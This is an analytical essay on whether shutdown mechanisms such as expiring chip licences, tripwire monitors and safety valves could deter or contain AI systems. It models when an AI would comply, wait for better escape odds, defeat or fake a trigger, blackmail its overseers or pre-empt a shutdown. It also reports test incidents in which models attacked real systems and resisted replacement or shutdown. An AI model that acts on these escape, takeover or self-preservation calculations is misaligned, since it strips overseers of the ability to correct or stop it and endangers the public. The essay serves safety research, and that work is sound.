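A more selective trigger would have to depend on what the AI was doing. Researchers call a monitor that looks for forbidden behaviour a tripwire. Conitzer notes that its designers may not know what to look for, particularly if the AI tries to avoid detection. The monitor would also need to be extremely accurate. If it checked ten million AI tasks a day and wrongly flagged only one in a billion, it would cause a false shutdown every 100 days on average.

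To do better, the monitor would have to understand plans, code and conversations about as well as the AI that produced them. It would have to be a highly capable AI with the power to turn off everyone else's AI. People would have to trust its judgement without being able to check it quickly, which was also Podvig's worry about AI in nuclear warning.

Conitzer tries to avoid needing such a monitor. He would give the AI the primary goal of being shut down, and put an off switch where only a dangerously capable system could reach it. A weaker system, unable to reach the switch, would pursue its second goal of being useful. He compares this to a safety valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high. For example, designers worried about a system's power to manipulate people might require it to solve puzzles about what other people are thinking before it could reach the switch.

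Conitzer also lists the assumptions needed for this to work, which he calls "rather strong". The designers must have thought of every dangerous capability. Capabilities must grow gradually enough for some system to reach the switch before a truly dangerous system appears. That system must press the switch at once, and people must then stop building stronger systems. With the valve, people must predict an AI's abilities instead of judging its conduct, and nobody has shown that this is easier.

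Barnett and Scher face a similar choice with their human switch. They note that false alarms "could be costly" and leave the right balance between false alarms and missed dangers to future research.

### A shutdown that nobody intended

Suppose the hospitals, the electricity company and a bank in one region all use AI from one data centre, and its chips follow Petrie's 2025 design. A storm cuts the power for ten minutes and also breaks the data centre's external connection. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore a lost connection. But in his design a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, and each licence works only once. When the electricity comes back, the chips have no allowance left and cannot receive a new licence while the connection is down.

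The bank holds back payments it cannot screen. Nurses return to paper charts, which the younger ones have never used. The electricity company plans its repairs by hand, which slows them, including the one technicians need before they can restore the connection. On the second day, somebody brings new licences on a storage device, one of Petrie's emergency measures, and the chips start again. The storm set off the switch although no AI had misbehaved, and it also damaged the services that people needed to recover from it, which makes this a common-cause failure.

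To prevent this from happening again, the operators could keep spare licences on site, as Petrie's firmware design allows. They could also ask for longer licences, or for an exemption for hospitals and power companies. Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures would rule out exemptions, for hospitals as well as armies, so the three bodies would face pressure to sign months in advance.

Each of these changes would also give a dangerous AI more time. Suppose the licensing service fails ten times a year, and one failure in ten lasts longer than a day, one in 100 longer than a week, and one in 1,000 longer than a month. If the chips hold a full licence when each failure begins, the choice looks like this:

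| Length of licence | Accidental shutdowns | How long an AI could run after people lost control |
|---|---|---|
| One day | One a year | Up to a day |
| One week | One in 10 years | Up to a week |
| One month | One in 100 years | Up to a month |

An operator who has just lived through the storm will want the option in the bottom row of the table. An accidental shutdown does visible damage that somebody has to answer for, while nobody sees the disaster that a short licence prevents. Each quiet year makes the precaution look less necessary. Competition adds to the pressure, because customers will prefer a data centre that never shuts down. Conitzer expects much the same after his safety valve opens. People might turn the system back on and make the switch harder to reach, which would defeat its purpose.

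Because a false shutdown would do far less harm than a nuclear war, society might reasonably accept a few each century, many more than the break-even point for nuclear systems. But loosening the trigger could make the shutdown come too late. If a hostile AI needed ten days to do irreparable damage, a weekly licence would stop it in time and a monthly one might not. The monthly licence would still eventually take away the AI's chips, but a shutdown after the damage would only be a punishment, and it would protect people only if the AI had expected it and cared.

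## Whether an automatic shutdown threat would deter an AI

Nuclear strategists could take a lot about their enemy for granted. Soviet and American leaders wanted to stay alive, knew what a missile would do to them, and could not copy themselves to another country. Anyone who hopes to deter an AI by threatening to shut it down has to check such things one at a time. Four conditions must hold:

- The AI values something that shutdown would take away.
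- It believes that the mechanism is real and switched on.
- It doubts that it could disable or escape the mechanism.
- It expects to keep running if it complies.

Words like "values" and "believes" only describe how a system behaves. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) count an AI as having goals if its actions tend to bring about particular outcomes, whether or not it is conscious.

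Most goals give a system some reason to keep running. Conitzer quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". But this reason only matters if the goal extends far enough into the future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might not have time to use stolen computing power. A chip licence that expires next week would not deter such an AI, because its task would be over by then.

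An AI may also care about more than its task. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that its goals could include respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would ruin many other goals it might have. He compares such an AI to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An explicit request from a person to shut down would also be evidence that something was going badly wrong, which the automatic lapse of a licence would not. The request might therefore restrain an AI that a timer would not, and the threat of automatic shutdown matters most for an AI that would ignore the request.

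### A worked choice

Suppose complying is worth c to the AI, successful defiance is worth v, and shutdown is worth 0. If the AI puts its chance of escaping the mechanism at s, defiance is worth s × v on average. The threat deters it when

c > s × v.

If c is 20, an ambitious AI that values successful defiance at 100 complies only if s is below 0.2, while a modest one that values it at 25 complies if s is below 0.8. The ambitious AI is therefore deterred only if it expects the mechanism to work more than four times in five, whereas a 9% chance of retaliation was enough in the two-move nuclear game. Schelling's rule gives the same figures. The ambitious AI stands to gain 80 by defying and to lose only 20, because shutdown can take away only what it already has, while the nuclear attacker risked 100 to gain 10.

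The number s covers both disbelief and escape. If the AI thinks the mechanism is real with probability b, and that it could escape a real one with probability e, then

s = 1 − b × (1 − e).

With b at 0.9 and e at 0.1, s is 0.19, which only just deters the ambitious AI. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the threat is a bluff, s is at least 0.5, however well the mechanism works.

Shutdown may also be worth more than 0 to the AI. It might be worth 10 if the AI expects a copy elsewhere to carry on some of its work, or expects people to restart it later. The ambitious AI then complies only if s is below about 0.11. The threat is therefore weaker when the chips are easy to restart, which is also what makes a false trigger tolerable. Erasing the AI would strengthen the threat but make mistakes harder to undo.

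Carlsmith's framework for this choice adds inhibition, his term for how much the AI dislikes what it would have to do along the way. If lying and breaking into computers lowered the ambitious AI's utility by 10 whether or not it succeeded, it would comply at any s below 0.3. Carlsmith thinks writers on AI safety pay too little attention to such combinations of partly good motives and limited opportunities. Societies control crime both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong.

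### When complying does not save the AI

The calculation so far assumes that an obedient AI keeps running, which Salib and Goldstein doubt. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals has a strong reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. An AI that understands this already expects people to turn it off, so a threat to punish it adds little.

Let q be the AI's estimate of the chance that people will shut it down or replace it even if it complies. Complying is then worth only (1 − q) × 20:

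| Chance of shutdown despite complying | Value of complying | Ambitious AI complies if s is below | Modest AI complies if s is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 90% | 2 | 2% | 8% |
| 100% | 0 | Never | Never |

In the bottom row, any chance of escape is worth taking. This result would be weaker if the AI's replacement pursued some of the same goals, because the AI would not lose everything it cared about.

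Small risks add up over time. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) describes an AI that earns one unit of reward at each step and values each step at 99% of the one before. If nobody ever shuts it down, its future is worth 100 units. A 1% risk of permanent shutdown at each step cuts this to about 50. By taking control from people, the AI would give up one step's reward but remove the risk, leaving it with 99 units minus its losses in the fight. It therefore fights unless those losses would exceed about 49 units.

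Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that a takeover can fail, that failure leaves the AI with nothing, and that fighting has no other downside. If complying carries no risk of shutdown, the AI complies whatever its chance of success. At a 1% risk per step, it complies only if that chance is below about 51%, and at a 10% risk, only if it is below about 9%. An unreliable shutdown mechanism could create such a risk by itself if its mistakes were permanent.

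People could promise to leave an obedient AI running, but Salib and Goldstein think the promise would not be credible, because nothing would hold people to it as AI became more capable. A right to keep running would also be roughly zero-sum, since whatever the AI gained from it, people would lose.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that complying would be worth more to them. People might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer, and both sides would gain from each deal. If the prospect of future trade raised c from 20 to 60, the ambitious AI would comply at any s below 0.6. A contract forbidding a takeover would be unenforceable, because nobody would be left to sue the AI. Trade also protects people only while they have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to offer for longer than many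 think, because even an AI that was better at everything might gain by leaving some work to them.

### Threats proposed on internet forums

Some contributors to online forums want a much larger threat than shutdown. One proposed a "stochastic dead man's switch", in which randomly chosen people would have devices implanted in their bodies before any superintelligence existed. If the carriers died in ways that were unlikely in normal life but likely in an AI takeover, the devices would set off nuclear bombs, electromagnetic weapons or anything else that would cause havoc. The AI would learn of the scheme from its training data, but would not know who the carriers were.

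This is close to Kahn's doomsday machine, but aimed at an AI, and a pandemic might set it off by mistake. The argument behind it is better than the device, though. An AI capable of spreading through space could keep everyone on Earth alive and comfortable while giving up almost nothing. If sparing humanity meant giving up 1 of the ambitious AI's 100, complying would be worth 99, and the threat would work at any s below 0.99. The same reasoning applies to a shutdown threat, which is easier to obey if it requires less of the AI.

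An AI could meet so small a demand and still take control of everything else. It could also defeat the trigger's purpose without setting it off, for example by keeping the carriers alive in captivity. Another contributor suggested stationing astronauts on an asteroid with orders to attack the Earth if its lights went out, but somebody replied that the AI would keep the lights on.

A third proposal is to give AI a strong wish to preserve itself, so that people have something to threaten. Any other attachment would also do, even one to a picture on the moon that people could burn by remote control. The proposer considered the objection that developers who could reliably instil such a wish could also instil a wish not to kill people, but replied that self-preservation is easier to specify because people disagree about ethics.

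The arithmetic partly supports this. If survival is worth an extra 100 to the ambitious AI, complying is worth 120 and successful defiance 200, so the threshold for s rises from 0.2 to 0.6. But valuing survival also gives a reason to resist to an AI that would otherwise have accepted being turned off, so developers would be creating the need for a deterrent.

### Defeating the device

An AI that could threaten everyone could probably also defeat the device meant to deter it. The paper *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence may not work on an AI outside human control that can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion about an AI that could very easily take over the world. Such an AI need not consider what happens if it fails, so it complies only if it prefers complying to a takeover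 that is certain to succeed.

One forum contributor compared the AI to a person kept in a cage by aliens about as clever as golden retrievers. The aliens will blow up the biosphere if they see the person outside the cage. But they ask the person for help with their research every day, and they have provided a laptop with an internet connection. A sensible person would deal with the bombs before leaving the cage.

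An AI could wait in the same way. If its chance of escape starts at 5% and doubles every year, it reaches the ambitious AI's threshold of 20% after two years. Until then the AI behaves well, and its owners may conclude that the threat is working or that they never needed it.

As with a nuclear dead hand, the evidence that convinces the AI the mechanism is real may also help it plan an escape. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* notes that developers already train AI on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour.

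Defenders of the idea have suggested building several mechanisms. If the AI has an 80% chance of defeating any one mechanism, and each attempt is independent, its chance of defeating eight is about 17%, low enough to deter even the ambitious AI. But a flaw that all eight shared would raise that chance back to about 80%, and eight mechanisms give eight times as many opportunities for a false trigger.

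A more convincing reply is that many AIs will be somewhere between helpless and unstoppable. Carlsmith expects a mixture of motives and limited opportunities to matter most for systems short of full superintelligence, which might do useful safety work in the meantime. A threat that held such systems back for two years would be worth making if people used the time.

### Pre-emption

A threat can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* starts from a standard model in which two sides contest a prize and war destroys part of it. If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of the prize, each side can expect to get 40% of it by fighting. Both can do better by making a deal, because they can then divide the 20% that war would have destroyed.

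Deals break down when the balance of power is about to change, because the side about to lose power cannot trust the other to keep its word later. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop such a change. Goldstein argues that an off switch creates the same problem, because an AI that accepted one would be weaker in every later dispute.

A half-built shutdown mechanism would be in the same position as the reactor. Suppose the ambitious AI puts its chance of escape at 50% today and expects it to fall to 10% when the mechanism goes live. Defiance is worth 50 now but only 10 afterwards, while complying is worth 20. The finished mechanism would deter this AI, but building it gives the AI a reason to defy before it is finished.

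The natural answer is to finish the shutdown system before any AI can interfere, and some forum contributors urge people to act now for this reason. The schedule is tight. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in off-switches could not be in wide use before mid-2032. Salib and Goldstein report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives even odds that AI will match people's general abilities by 2030.

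People may strike first too. In Saklakov's model, people shut down an AI if they know it would lose nothing by fighting, and the AI fights if it foresees the shutdown. Salib and Goldstein describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disable the other whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

A deterrent that worked could break this cycle, because people would have less reason to attack an AI that would be worse off if it fought. But both sides would have to see that it worked. Goldstein expects them to disagree about who would win, because no such war has happened, tests measure AI's abilities poorly, and each side has reason to bluff. If people put the ambitious AI's chance of escape at 5% and the AI puts it at 30%, people will rely on a threat that does not deter the AI.

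### Blackmail

Anyone who can trigger the switch can use it for blackmail. Under Buterin's plan, any of the three signing bodies could threaten to stop most of the world's industrial AI computing unless it got what it wanted. Someone carrying one of the forum's implants might threaten to set off the bombs. A blackmailer could demand more if hospitals and banks depended more on AI.

The AI itself might use the mechanism for blackmail. If it learned how to cause a false trigger, it could demand concessions from the people who had built the mechanism to restrain the AI, in return for leaving the mechanism alone.

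A shutdown threat also works for anyone who controls it. An AI that obeys to avoid shutdown has the same reason to obey a thief who has stolen the signing keys, or an official who wants help with a coup. If its controllers keep demanding more, complying becomes less and less attractive to the AI, until defiance looks better.

Designers can reduce these risks by dividing control, so that no single person or body can stop the chips. They can also remove the manual control and leave only the automatic trigger, though this would not stop an AI that can fake the trigger. Backup services that work without the AI would also help, because a blackmailer who can cause only a few hours of inconvenience has little to bargain with.

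### Removing or reversing the wish to keep running

Researchers have also tried to remove the motive for resisting shutdown. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid. The agents could press a button to make the game longer. After training, they collected almost as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, but chose roughly at random between a short game and a long one.

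Thorstad objects that this reduces performance too much, since an agent that is indifferent to a longer game passes up any coins it could have collected in one. This indifference would also make deterrence by shutdown impossible, because an AI that is indifferent to how long it runs has no reason to disable its off switch or to be deterred by it.

Conitzer's safety valve would instead make shutdown what the AI wants most. The AI would be in a deliberately weak sandbox, or sealed-off computing environment, inside a stronger one, with the off switch between the two. Designers worried about the AI gaining free access to the web, for example, can set up a website that opens the inner sandbox when anyone visits it, and give the AI the address. An AI that could manipulate people could probably persuade someone to visit.

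In the worked example, the AI might now value shutdown at 100 and continuing to work at 20. Such an AI has no reason to attack people to stay on. Conitzer also suggests a version in which people promise to shut the AI down if it does its other work well. That promise also has a credibility problem, because once the AI has proved useful, its owners gain by keeping it on.

The AI might also seek shutdown in the wrong way. Conitzer does not want it to blow up the world, or to build other AIs first to make sure that nobody turns it back on. It might also delay its own shutdown to help similar AIs with theirs, reasoning that they would then do the same for it. Conitzer would make acting quickly and with restraint part of the goal, but admits that such a goal is hard to state precisely.

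Combining the valve with a dead hand would be dangerous, because if a data centre's chips stop when its operators die, an AI that wants to be off has a reason to kill the operators. Designers would have to make the proper switch much easier to reach, or use only one of the two safeguards.

Training could also produce the opposite fault. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that comes to value steps towards shutdown for their own sake. It might then stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

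Even if a valve worked as intended, an AI might find the way out and shut down after people had depended on it for years. To reduce this risk, Conitzer prefers puzzles that a system either solves immediately or never solves. An AI might also waste time looking for the exit, but he thinks designers could make it worthwhile for the AI to give up quickly and get on with its work.

One clear advantage of his proposal over a threat is that people would not have to convince the AI that they would punish it. But they would have to give it the right goal, and developers who could do that reliably would have less need for a safety valve.

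### Evidence from present models

The most useful evidence on whether current models would believe a threat comes from accidents. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real.

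One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 was evidently able to recognise the signs but interpreted them differently while pursuing a task.

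An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack when it realised its mistake, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on.

A model that dismisses evidence in this way might also dismiss a warning about a shutdown mechanism. If the ambitious AI thought there was a 60% chance that the warning was only part of a test, s would be at least 0.6, three times its threshold. A model that believes everything is simulated can disregard the threat and still want the prize. Mythos 5, for example, was trying to complete an exercise, and it noted several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

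Other results are more encouraging. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it recognised as real, because it assumed the company was part of the exercise, but it went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

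These incidents provide evidence about the models' beliefs but little about their ambitions. Nobody had threatened the models with shutdown, and Anthropic found no sign that they were pursuing anything beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. The newer models did harm only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. A rehearsal of a shutdown threat would have the same weakness, because a model might behave differently if it recognised the rehearsal.

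Some models have resisted in tests that threatened them with replacement or shutdown, though Thorstad notes that clearer instructions and reasons have often reduced or ended the resistance.

The accidents and tests do not show how a more capable system would respond. Thorstad points out that a model's behavior when little is at stake is weak evidence of what it would do if continuing meant a catastrophe. The model might take an urgent warning more seriously, or it might have more to gain by ignoring it. Calculation is unlikely to answer the question either, because Saklakov shows that working out whether a complex AI would gain by fighting can be too hard in practice.

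Good behaviour from a weak model also doesn't show whether the model is ambitious or modest. Either kind complies when it estimates its chance of escape at 1%. They begin to behave differently only when that chance passes 20%, which gives the ambitious one a reason to stop complying.
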